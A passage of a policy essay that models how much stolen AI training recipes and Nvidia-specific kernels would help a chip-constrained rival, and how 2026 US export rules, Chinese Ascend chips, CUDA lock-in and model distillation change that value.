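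The recipe mostly affects a and kernels mostly affect k. An improvement generally belongs in a if it reduces the number of arithmetic operations that training needs, and in k if it reduces only the time the chips take to perform them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so its kernels belong in k. Pipeline schedules such as DualPipe are harder to classify, because they save only time but engineers can apply the idea to any chips.

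N and O should count the chips that one laboratory can bring together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also treats concentration in a single laboratory as more important than national totals. It estimates those totals at 14.3 million AI accelerators for the United States and 4.6 million for China at the end of 2025.

Now suppose the thief gets slightly better kernels, so that k rises by a small amount Δk. Effective compute rises by aNΔk. Dividing by E gives the proportional change:

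ΔE/E = NΔk/(kN + O) = [kN/(kN + O)] × (Δk/k)

The term in square brackets is the share of the rival's effective compute that comes from Nvidia chips. Kernels that are 1% faster therefore raise effective compute by 1% for a rival with only Nvidia chips, by 0.6% for one that gets 60% of its effective compute from them, and by 0.1% for one that gets 10%.

A small improvement Δa in the recipe adds (kN + O)Δa to effective compute. Dividing by E gives a proportional gain of Δa/a, because the terms for the rival's chips cancel. A 1% better recipe therefore raises every rival's effective compute by 1%, whatever chips the rival has. The absolute gain is still larger for rivals with more effective compute.

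The whole gain from a theft, E − (N + O), is the sum of two parts:

(a − 1)(N + O) + a(k − 1)N

Export controls that take away Nvidia chips shrink both parts. The first part shrinks because the rival has less computing power to improve, and losing Ascend chips would have the same effect. Only the second part depends on lock-in. If the thief takes only a recipe, k is 1 and the second part is zero, so it doesn't matter who made the chips.

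### The three rivals with illustrative numbers

Let a = 1.5 and k = 1.2. Both numbers are illustrative, because nobody outside a leading laboratory can measure how much its private code would add. The value of k is close to the 18% speedup from doubling the speed of attention kernels.

For a, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a real example of how much a company can gain through its own research. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 needed 2.5 times fewer operations than its predecessor, K2, to reach the same loss on text held back from training. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* lists the changes that Moonshot credits: two new architectural features, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. A stolen recipe with a = 1.5 would be worth much less than that gain.

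| Rival | Nvidia units | Other units | Kernels only | Recipe only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | 100 | 0 | 120 | 150 | 180 |
| Mixed holder | 60 | 40 | 112 | 150 | 168 |
| Domestic-chip user | 10 | 90 | 102 | 150 | 153 |
| Domestic-chip user, after porting | 10 | 90 | 111 | 150 | 166.5 |

All three rivals start from 100 units. The kernels are worth ten times as much to the renter as to the domestic-chip user, while the recipe adds 50 units for each. To gain as much from the kernels as from the recipe, the renter would need kernels that make its chips 1.5 times as productive. The mixed holder would need a factor of about 1.8, and the domestic-chip user a factor of 6, which is implausible for a team that already has decent code.

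With these values, each Nvidia unit that the controls remove lowers the value of stealing both the recipe and the kernels by 0.8 units. Removing a unit of any other chip lowers it by 0.5. The 0.3 difference comes from lock-in. If the rival replaced every lost Nvidia unit with an equal amount of work from Ascends, the theft would lose only 0.3 units of value for each unit replaced, and the controls would have done little to reduce the recipe's value.

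If porting recovers half of the kernel gain, as in the last row of the table, the stolen code makes the other chips 10% more productive. Effective compute from the kernels alone is then 12 + 99 = 111 units, and adding the recipe gives 166.5. Nine of the 11 units gained from the kernels come from ported code. For a rival like this, the value of stolen kernels depends much more on how easily they can be ported than on how many Nvidia chips the rival has smuggled.

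A small gain can still determine whether a rival can carry out a frontier training run. Suppose such a run needed 160 units. With the recipe alone, every rival would have 150. Adding the kernels would take the renter and the mixed holder past 160, but the domestic-chip user would get there only after porting them. In that case, a laboratory would be wrong to dismiss its kernels as a minor addition to the recipe, though it would rarely know where the threshold was.

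Multiplying together the gains from a list of stolen techniques tends to overstate a. Gundlach and colleagues measured the individual improvements that separate a modern transformer from an LSTM, the older kind of language model. Multiplying those gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving in computing power, but the actual saving from all the improvements together was 7.9-fold. Techniques often fix the same weakness, so having one reduces the benefit of the next. Multiplying a by k, as the formula does, is more reliable because running fewer operations and running each one faster are mostly separate savings.

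### Subtracting what the rival already has

The units describe what the rival can do with its existing code, so a laboratory must measure k against that code. It could easily use the standard public kernels as the baseline by mistake. If the laboratory's kernels make its chips 20% more productive than the public ones do, k is 1.2 only for a rival that still uses the public ones. If the rival's own kernels already make its chips 15% more productive than the public ones do, k is 1.2/1.15, or about 1.04. The renter's gain from stolen kernels then falls from 20 units to 4.3, the mixed holder's from 12 to 2.6, and the domestic-chip user's from 2 to 0.4.

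A rival can get a lot of good Nvidia code for free. Nvidia publishes NCCL and CUTLASS, a library of templates for writing fast matrix kernels. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes an addition to NCCL for the traffic between experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had released its own library for that job a year earlier.

DeepSeek's library was part of a larger release. On February 21, 2025, the company announced that it would publish five code repositories over the following week, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek announces open source initiative and revealed FlashMLA model* (2025). DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* describes FlashMLA as a kernel for the attention step when a model generates text. It reaches 580 trillion operations per second on an H800, nearly 60% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The index also describes DeepGEMM, which works in 8-bit numbers, and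 DeepEP, which handles traffic within and between servers and lets the user decide how much of each chip to devote to communication. DeepEP therefore does much of the work of V3's reserved processing units, which ran some of the most Nvidia-specific code in that system.

Moonshot went further in July 2026, when it released three pieces of infrastructure along with K3's weights. One of them, MoonEP, evens out the work among chips that hold different experts. With the usual way of dividing experts, the router may send far more tokens to one chip than to another, and the other chips then wait for the busiest one. According to Moonshot AI's *MoonEP*, the library temporarily copies overloaded experts to less busy chips so that every chip receives exactly S × K tokens, where S is the number of tokens each chip starts with and K is the number of experts each token uses. After the backward pass,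 the library sends the copies' adjustments back to the original experts.

This balance also saves memory. As codepointer explains, DeepEP has to reserve space for S × K × R tokens in case all R chips send every token to the same chip. MoonEP needs space for S × K tokens and a little padding. MoonEP depends on fast links between the chips, because it has to copy an expert's weights to a chip before the chip can use them.

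Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library* (2026) calls MoonEP a key component in K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain. It can have contributed only indirectly, because the 2.5 figure measures operations, and a communication library doesn't change how many operations a model needs. But K3 has 896 experts in each layer, and without good load balancing that design might have been too slow to train. A thief who took the recipe without the communication code might therefore get less than the full value of *a*. The formula treats the two gains as independent, which is a simplification in cases like this.

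A second release, AgentENV, runs the isolated virtual machines used in K3's reinforcement learning. Moonshot created 51 million of them for training and evaluation. The software can pause a machine in about a tenth of a second while the model is thinking. This saves a lot of computing resources, because thinking can take up 98% of a machine's lifetime. The code runs on ordinary processors, so a thief with any kind of accelerator would be able to use a laboratory's private equivalent, but the free version makes that equivalent less worth stealing.

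The third release, *FlashKDA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows what a company may prefer to keep. It provides kernels for Moonshot's own attention method, KDA, on Hopper and later Nvidia chips. 吕 reports that on an H20 these kernels processed prompts 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the baseline. But codepointer notes that the release covers only the forward pass. Moonshot kept the backward pass, which training requires, along with the kernel for generating text and a tool for dividing long inputs among processing units.

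A developer without Moonshot's backward pass could use flash-linear-attention, a public library that includes the same operation. Suppose the private version is twice as fast and the operation takes 20% of a training run. Stealing it would cut the running time by 10%, so k would be about 1.11. Both inputs are guesses, but they suggest that even a valuable private kernel provides a modest speedup when a working public one exists.

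American kernels would probably not add much for DeepSeek or Moonshot on Hopper chips. Both companies write kernels good enough for others to adopt, and Moonshot can also use K3 to improve its own. For them, k between 1.0 and 1.1 seems reasonable. It could be 1.2 or more for a company with plenty of Nvidia chips and less experienced engineers, so a laboratory that considers only the most skilled rivals will underestimate the risk.

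One reason these values might be too low is that a laboratory's private code is a system its engineers have tuned as a whole, while public libraries are components. The Shenzhen team's large gain in utilization on Ascends came from this kind of tuning. Nvidia users start with better software but still have to do some of it, particularly for runs on tens of thousands of chips.

The other reason concerns Blackwell. Moonshot built FlashKDA's matrix arithmetic on instructions from the Ampere generation so that the kernel would work on several generations of chip. As a result, it doesn't use the newest generation's special matrix instructions. A private Blackwell kernel could be further ahead of the public alternatives, but fewer of a rival's chips could run it. If only 17 of the mixed holder's 100 units come from Blackwell chips, kernels that improve those by 20% and do nothing for the rest would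 raise its total to 103.4. That gain is hardly more than the domestic-chip user gets from general Nvidia kernels.

Free substitutes for an American laboratory's recipe are harder to find. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none about GPT-4's architecture, data or algorithms in 2023. They conclude that such advances now spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Chinese laboratories have published a lot about their own recipes, so the relevant value of a is the advantage of the secret American methods over the published Chinese ones. That advantage may be small in some areas. In July, K3 scored 57.1 on a broad index of model ability, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But K3 trailed by wide margins in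 research-level reasoning, and its scores may partly reflect the alleged distillation of Fable, so they are poor evidence of how much Moonshot's researchers know.

### Delay and shelf life

The formula has no term for time. A thief benefits from stolen code only between the day it starts working and the day it stops giving an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight's useful period its shelf life and note that it can end when a better technique replaces the insight or when other researchers discover it themselves.

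If the shelf life is L months and the thief needs D months to put the code to use, a gain of G units yields G × (L − D) unit-months, or nothing if D is longer than L. For the domestic-chip user, a set of kernels that stay useful for a year adds 2 units on its Nvidia servers at once, which yields 24 unit-months. Porting the kernels adds 9 units but takes six months, so it yields another 54. The total is 78, compared with 132 if porting were instant. If the kernels stayed useful for only six months, the theft would yield 12, because they would lose their value just as the port was finished.

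The recipe loses much less value to delay. If the same rival took a month to adopt it, then gained 50 units for the remaining eleven months, the total would be 550 unit-months. This estimate is generous, because a developer can change its data or architecture only when it starts a new run. It also assumes that the gain stays constant and then disappears, whereas real advantages usually fade.

Portable insights can also stay useful through several generations of models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every later model. Few kernels stay useful that long at the frontier, because each new generation of Nvidia chips requires different ones.

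However, a kernel can stay useful to a thief for longer than to its owner. An American laboratory that has moved to Blackwell may regard its old Hopper kernels as obsolete, while a Chinese company with new H200s could use them for years. The laboratory should therefore estimate a kernel's useful life from the chips the rival has.

### Code that a thief can only read

The formula also treats a kernel as worthless to a rival whose chips cannot run it. That is too low, because the source code still shows an engineer exactly which calculations to perform, in what order and with what precision, so the engineer has less to work out before writing a version for another chip.

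Moonshot's public FlashKDA code is a good example. Moore Threads, a Chinese chip maker, sells GPUs that cannot run Nvidia's machine code and have their own programming platform, MUSA. Moore Threads' *FlashKDA Compatibility Wrapper (flash_kda)* describes a package with the same name and commands as Moonshot's. A program written for FlashKDA can call it in the same way, but the package uses kernels that Moore Threads supplies for its own chips instead of Moonshot's. One command, which reports how much working memory the kernel needs, always returns zero because the replacement manages its memory differently. Moore Threads kept the command so that existing programs would not break.

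Moore Threads had done something similar with DeepSeek's DeepEP. For *MT DeepEP*, its engineers adapted the code to the company's GPUs and the links between them. A version was online by March 4, 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released the original, which is a short time for code so closely tied to Nvidia hardware. But both cases come from a GPU maker, so they are weaker evidence about the Ascend, and an adaptation that works may still run slowly.

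Private repositories are likely to contain the same kinds of information that made this possible. Chen and colleagues list the type and shape of every input to FlashKDA and include a test that requires the kernel's output to match that of a simple PyTorch version exactly. An engineer or an AI agent can use such a test to tell when a replacement is correct. The simple version is also very short. KDA gives each part of an attention layer a table of 128 by 128 numbers as its memory. For every token, the program fades old entries, erases what the new one would overlap with, writes the new one and reads out a result. codepointer notes that these steps take three lines in the public reference code.

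Reading a kernel can also reveal a choice that improves the recipe. The fading step in KDA multiplies each row of the table by a factor between 0 and 1. When an earlier version processed 16 tokens at a time, it had to divide by products of these factors, and a factor close to zero could push the result outside the range of a 16-bit number. Moonshot avoided this by doing some of the work with a slower calculation. For K3, it changed the model instead, so that no factor can fall below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. This keeps the numbers in range, so the fast matrix units can do all of the work.

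Someone reading the code would see little more than a limit of −5 among the settings. Anyone designing a new model could adopt the limit, and it would probably help on any chip that uses the same 16-bit format. A thief could learn it from a Hopper kernel without owning a Hopper chip. In the formula, the limit belongs in a, and the instructions that make the kernel fast on Nvidia's hardware belong in k.

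A thief can gain from stolen code by running it or by reading it, and the thief's skill affects the two gains differently. DeepSeek's engineers may have little use for another team's working kernel when they have a good one of their own, but they would quickly notice an unfamiliar trick in it. A weaker team could run the same kernel on its Nvidia chips without understanding why it was fast.

### Research compute and the scale of the rival

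A rival that steals a more efficient recipe does not necessarily catch up with the laboratory that invented it. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with the money it already spends. In their example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the large investor has moved further ahead.

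The basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement. If a leader keeps its improvements secret, its advantage is larger, and a theft removes only the part that came from secrecy. Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of computing power and a private recipe that makes each unit 1.5 times as effective. It then has 15 times the effective compute of a rival with 100 units. After the rival steals the recipe, the ratio falls to 10. The leader keeps the advantage from having more chips, which export controls help preserve.

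That advantage matters less if performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues observe that software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which extra computing power barely improved it. If a dangerous capability is one that a model either has or lacks, a rival may not care that someone else has a better model. The theft would then be worth whatever the rival gained by reaching the capability sooner.

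So far a has been the same for every rival, but Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence against this assumption. They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where training with the new method and C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old method and C operations. If f is constant, every developer saves the same proportion of operations, but if f rises with C, large developers save a larger proportion.

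They trained small LSTM and transformer models. To reach an easy level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM, and to reach a harder one, it needed 29 times less. They extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, added published estimates for methods they had not tested, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a later correction to how developers balanced a model's size against its amount of training data. At small scales, the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

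An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), reached a different conclusion. This study, the source of the estimate that computing requirements halved every eight months, fitted statistical models to published results and found that scale-dependent gains were negligible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains why scale dependence matters, using a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. A method that lifts the whole line gives every developer the same increase in capability whatever their compute budget, while a method that makes the line steeper gives a larger increase to developers with larger budgets.

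The difference would greatly affect the value of a stolen recipe. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 63% a year while the computing power behind notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At those rates, halving a developer's computing power would divide the advantage by about 1.27. Suppose a stolen recipe behaved like that and was worth a = 1.5 to a rival with 100 units. If chip controls cut the rival to 50 units, a would fall to about 1.18. The theft would then add 9 units, compared with 25 if a had stayed at 1.5 and 50 if there had been no controls. In that case chip controls would protect recipes well even without lock-in.

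*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, another stolen algorithm would be worth nothing until the thief got more chips. This limiting case is useful but probably doesn't describe Chinese laboratories well. DeepSeek trained V3 with roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 300 times the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues used for their largest estimates. A company at that scale would already get most of the benefit from the methods they studied.

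The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights, almost 100,000 times fewer than K3, so the big numbers depend on a long extrapolation. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including those that separate a modern transformer from an early one, gave about the same proportional gain at every scale. A constant a is therefore a fair assumption for an ordinary secret, such as a better optimizer setting. It could be badly wrong for a rare secret as important as the transformer, and for newer reinforcement learning methods, which the experiments did not cover.

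Scale dependence can also make theft more attractive to a rival with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments and help only in large ones. A company without enough chips for large experiments may never discover such a method. Stealing it would spare the company both the search and the risk of giving up too early.

The savings could be large, because experiments may use far more computing power than final runs. Suppose the domestic-chip user puts 20 of its 100 units into final runs and 80 into experiments. If it learned from stolen research records which quarter of the experiments to skip, it could move 20 units to final runs and double their size. That would be worth as much as the renter's entire gain from stolen kernels, and it would not require running any stolen code.

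## How chip policy and code security affect each other over time

Export policy affects how many Nvidia chips a Chinese company can get and which chips its engineers learn to program. An analyst can hold the company's chips and skills fixed when estimating the value of a single code theft, but both change over several years. The policy also changes often. In 2026, BIS loosened the controls in January, restated an older requirement in May, and extended licensing to foreign rentals in November.

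### The 2026 chip rules

Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to requests to sell advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell chips are too fast.

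The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that the computing power shipped to China is no more than half of what American customers received. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name any remote users based in China. These conditions make a licensed H200 much easier to trace than a smuggled one, but none of them covers the software that runs on it.

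Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS could not approve any H200 licenses if it applied the rule in good faith, because American buyers were already waiting for chips. BIS later approved hundreds of thousands of chips. Exporters can't tell how strict case-by-case review will be until officials start deciding cases.

On May 31, BIS published guidance saying that exporters need a license to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company operates (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). BIS said the requirement dated from 2023. A gap had opened in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide licensing. The guidance restricted new purchases but let data centers keep using and servicing the chips that subsidiaries had already bought.

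Renting remained legal because BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover cloud computing (see the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in Shanghai.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, narrows this exception. A seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center supplying a significant amount of computing power (more than 12,000,000 TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to a group linked so that they work as one. It also applies when an operator starts using chips it already owns to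 serve Chinese customers.

Data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That penalty would worry an operator that plans to keep buying American chips much more than one that has all the chips it needs.

BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another exemption covers the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The chips in such a system can also train a language model, so preventing misuse under this exemption depends on the operator's checks.

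### The size of training run that the threshold allows

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. At its peak an H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold in chips is then

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The figure is the same for the H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second, so roughly 330 B200s reach the threshold.

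DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, which took two months on 2,048 chips. The same run would take 146 days on 760 similar chips. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore still train a model of that class without anyone needing a license, but frontier models are out of reach. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take five days on 50,000 GB300s, which works out to about two years on 330 Blackwell chips.

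Splitting a large rental into small ones is not a practical way to preserve the present market. The chips abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100-equivalents, would have to be spread over more than 1,300 unlinked data centers, and no training run could use more than one of them. But a developer can spread experiments across sites, because each runs separately, and a few hundred chips are enough to test stolen kernels. The rule therefore restricts a thief's final training run far more than the research leading up to it.

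### Early responses to the November rule

Suppliers reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or canceled since the rule. Companies are probably being cautious until they know how readily BIS will grant licenses, so some of this business may return.

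According to the summary, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training into China and run finished models abroad. That division makes sense under the threshold, because only pre-training needs one large cluster.

If the forecast is right, the usefulness of stolen code will depend on which chips Chinese laboratories train on. Stolen Nvidia kernels would need porting to run on Ascends, but they would run unchanged on smuggled Blackwell servers, where no foreign operator could cut the thief off. Patel and colleagues had opposed a ban on foreign rentals partly for this reason, and partly because renting gives Chinese laboratories slightly less reason to use Chinese chips. The November rule therefore makes enforcing smuggling laws more important to code security.

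Chinese companies also have a legal alternative that doesn't involve moving training to China. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A thief would probably be reluctant to run stolen American code in those data centers.

### The move to Chinese chips

Opponents of the controls argue that scarcity pushes China to do without Nvidia. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, contends that the controls only led the country to build its own AI hardware. The worry for code security is that every laboratory that switches to Ascend chips improves the tools and skills a thief needs to port stolen kernels, so the controls gradually weaken the lock-in that makes those kernels hard to use.

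A small model helps to judge how much this matters. As before, N is a rival's computing power from Nvidia chips, and O is its computing power from other chips. If stolen kernels make the Nvidia chips 20% more productive, and porting the kernels to the other chips recovers a fraction r of that gain, the kernels add 0.2 × (N + rO) units of computing power. The figures below are invented for a case where export controls cut the supply of Nvidia chips but speed up both Chinese chip production and porting.

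| Year and policy | N | O | r | Units added by stolen kernels | Gain as a share of N + O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, no controls | 80 | 20 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 17% |
| Year 1, controls | 40 | 30 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 13% |
| Year 3, no controls | 140 | 30 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 18% |
| Year 3, controls | 40 | 80 | 0.7 | 19.2 | 16% |

Under controls, the kernels are worth twice as much to the rival in the third year as in the first. This increase does not mean the controls backfired, because a rival free to buy Nvidia chips would gain even more in the third year, 30.4 units against 19.2. Most of that difference comes from the controlled rival having less computing power. The part due to lock-in has shrunk, as the gap between the percentages falls from about four points to two.

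The outcome depends heavily on how fast O can grow, and so far China has had trouble producing enough chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, including 653,000 910Cs. Many of the chips contained dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of the export rules while its Chinese supplier, SMIC, struggled to expand. Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million would cover about two years of production at the 2025 rate.

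High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) cites analysts who expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 unless it could import more of this memory. It adds that Huawei's own plans don't include a chip that can compete with the H200 before the end of 2027.

Controls on chip production therefore help preserve the effect that controls on chip sales would otherwise erode. The November rule strengthens the production controls by giving foundries such as TSMC fewer ways to accept advanced designs from companies in restricted countries. If Huawei obtained a few million more foreign dies, Chinese laboratories could replace Nvidia chips much faster, and most of their engineers would learn to port code in the process.

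Scarcity only partly explains the switch. Beijing has held back H200s that the United States was willing to sell, and DeepSeek's reported plan to train V5 on Ascends fits that policy. American controls probably speed up the switch, but removing them might not stop it.

### The motive to steal

Export controls may also make theft more tempting. According to the summary of an interview with Jing Yang of The Information (Leong, 2026, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*), DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than computing power to spend it on. A company in that position has a strong reason to pay for anything that gets more work out of its chips.

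Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and can buy more at a price of 1 per unit. A stolen recipe that makes every chip 1.5 times as productive adds 50 units, saving the developer 50. Then suppose controls cut its computing power to 40 units and raise the price to 4.5, the markup in the disputed Moonshot rental. The recipe now adds only 20 units, but buying those would cost 90. The recipe is therefore worth almost twice as much to the developer as before, even though it adds less computing power.

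The expected loss to the laboratory that owns the recipe is the probability of a theft multiplied by the damage. If controls reduce the damage from 50 units to 20, they raise the expected loss only if thefts become more than two and a half times as likely. Nobody has published data on how strongly theft attempts respond to the price of chips. A state intelligence service already had ample reason to steal, so its attempts seem unlikely to increase that much. Attempts by insiders who sell secrets could increase more, because a desperate buyer can offer them more money.

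Chip shortages also encourage legitimate research into using less compute, as they did when DeepSeek designed V3. A company that develops its own efficient methods gains less from stealing another company's.

In the November rule, BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the harmful uses of advanced AI models, alongside espionage and cyberattacks. If AI agents do more of the hacking, limiting a rival's computing power would also limit how much hacking it can attempt. The effect may be modest, since hacking agents only need to run trained models, and Huawei's Ascend chips do that fairly well.

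### The case for keeping China dependent on CUDA

Some American officials want to preserve lock-in by selling chips to China. They argue that developers who use Nvidia's chips build up code and skills for CUDA, which makes it hard to leave. They also say that selling to China keeps its developers on American technology, brings revenue to American companies, and denies Huawei the customers it needs to improve its software. If the United States refuses to sell, they argue, Chinese companies will have to do the work of switching, and once they have done it they may never come back.

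Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said "Winning the AI race = market share." David Sacks, another adviser, warned that China was exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek models and that America would lose large parts of the world unless its own technology was as easy to buy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar appeal in April 2026. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* quotes him as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

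The argument has some merit for code security. Chinese laboratories that stayed with CUDA would have little reason to improve the porting tools that a thief needs, so r would stay low. But N would be high, and a thief with plenty of Nvidia chips wouldn't need to port anything. The renter described earlier depends completely on CUDA, and it gains the most from stolen kernels of the three invented rivals. Lock-in protects code only from a rival that lacks Nvidia chips. Tang and Tran (2026) conclude in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their short-term shortage of computing power for frontier training, and the sales would help a thief in the same way.

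Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), writing in Just Security, dispute the idea that the United States could later exploit China's dependence on American chips by cutting off supplies. They argue that an AI chip is more like a generator than a power company. The seller cannot control a generator once it is running, and the owner can later replace it or combine it with others. They think Beijing would pursue its own chip industry whatever America sold, so the sales would only speed up China's progress in the meantime.

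AI Frontiers disputes that selling hardware wins loyalty to the rest of American technology. It counts 103 Chinese models for 2024, 100 of them trained on American hardware, and says the chips did nothing to make their developers use American models. Officials cite Huawei's 5G equipment as a precedent, but that equipment came tied to Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip runs any model. In response to Sacks, AI Frontiers says that Huawei was not exporting AI chips at all and was unlikely to start before it could meet demand at home. It prefers renting out chips in American data centers, where the provider can vet customers and stop large training runs.

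The critic Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang makes many conflicting claims, for example that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China already has all the manufacturing capability it needs. These claims are in tension because selling Nvidia's chips won't create much dependence if Chinese chips are good substitutes, and refusing to sell them does China a lot of harm if Chinese chips are poor ones. A defender can answer that Chinese chips are poor substitutes now but would become good ones under pressure. That answer is coherent, but it holds only if the controls are a main cause of China's effort, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s suggests that they aren't.

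Officials have also weakened the strategy by announcing it. According to Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift*, remarks by Sacks and two cabinet secretaries spread on Chinese social media, where people read them as an admission that America allowed the H20 only because it was downgraded and selling it would hold Huawei back. Buyers who have heard this have good reason to keep a second supplier.

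Nvidia's help to its customers also affects the value of stolen code. Patel and colleagues call it an open secret that the company works directly with Chinese laboratories to optimize their models for its chips. To the extent that this is true, those laboratories already have better Nvidia kernels than they would write alone, and they have less to gain from stealing American ones. This hardly counts as protection, because the same help makes every chip they hold more productive.

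### Distillation

A rival can sometimes gain a stronger model's abilities without its code by distilling it. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The White House accuses Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model.

DeepSeek documented how well the method can work when it released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It trained smaller public models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. A 32-billion-weight model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition test. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model with extensive reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved only 47%.

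The training takes very little computing power. If 800,000 answers averaged 5,000 tokens, they would contain 4 billion tokens. Training a model like V3 on them once would take about 10²¹ operations. A cluster at the November threshold, running at 40% utilization, could finish in about an hour, so limits on rented chips hardly affect this step. Chinese chips could do it too, since the Shenzhen team has already post-trained a larger model on Ascends. Because the rival sees only answers, even perfect protection of the training code would not prevent this training.

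Still, distillation is only a partial substitute for chips and code. The developer needs a good model to start from, and pre-training that model takes thousands of times more computing power than distillation does. DeepSeek concluded in its paper that going beyond current abilities might still require stronger starting models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The developer also doesn't learn from distillation how to build the next model, so it has to repeat the process whenever the leader improves.

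The leading laboratory can also make distillation harder by banning accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, hiding its model's reasoning, or keeping its strongest model for internal use. These measures do not make its code more secure. A rival that loses access to the model's answers has more to gain from stealing the methods, so a laboratory that stops releasing its best models should expect its code to become more valuable to thieves.

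### When the policies reinforce each other and when they conflict

Chip controls and code security support each other best when the stolen material is new Nvidia-specific code and the rival can't get enough chips of any kind. Sales controls then limit how many machines the rival has that can run the code without porting, and production controls limit how many Huawei Ascend chips could run it after porting. Each new Nvidia generation renews this protection for a while. AI agents have probably already weakened it considerably for individual kernels, and DeepSeek's V5 could weaken it for pre-training code.

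Licensed sales undermine code security because every batch of H200s gives its buyer hardware that can run a laboratory's old Hopper kernels. Tighter controls can also undermine it if they raise the price of computing power enough to attract more thieves and laboratories don't improve their defenses. If scarcity pushes China to Ascend chips and the controls don't limit how many Huawei can make, China is no longer locked in to Nvidia and recovers much of its computing power.

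Code security supports chip controls by keeping a rival from using a stolen training recipe to make up for its chip shortage. Chip controls do much less to protect the recipe.

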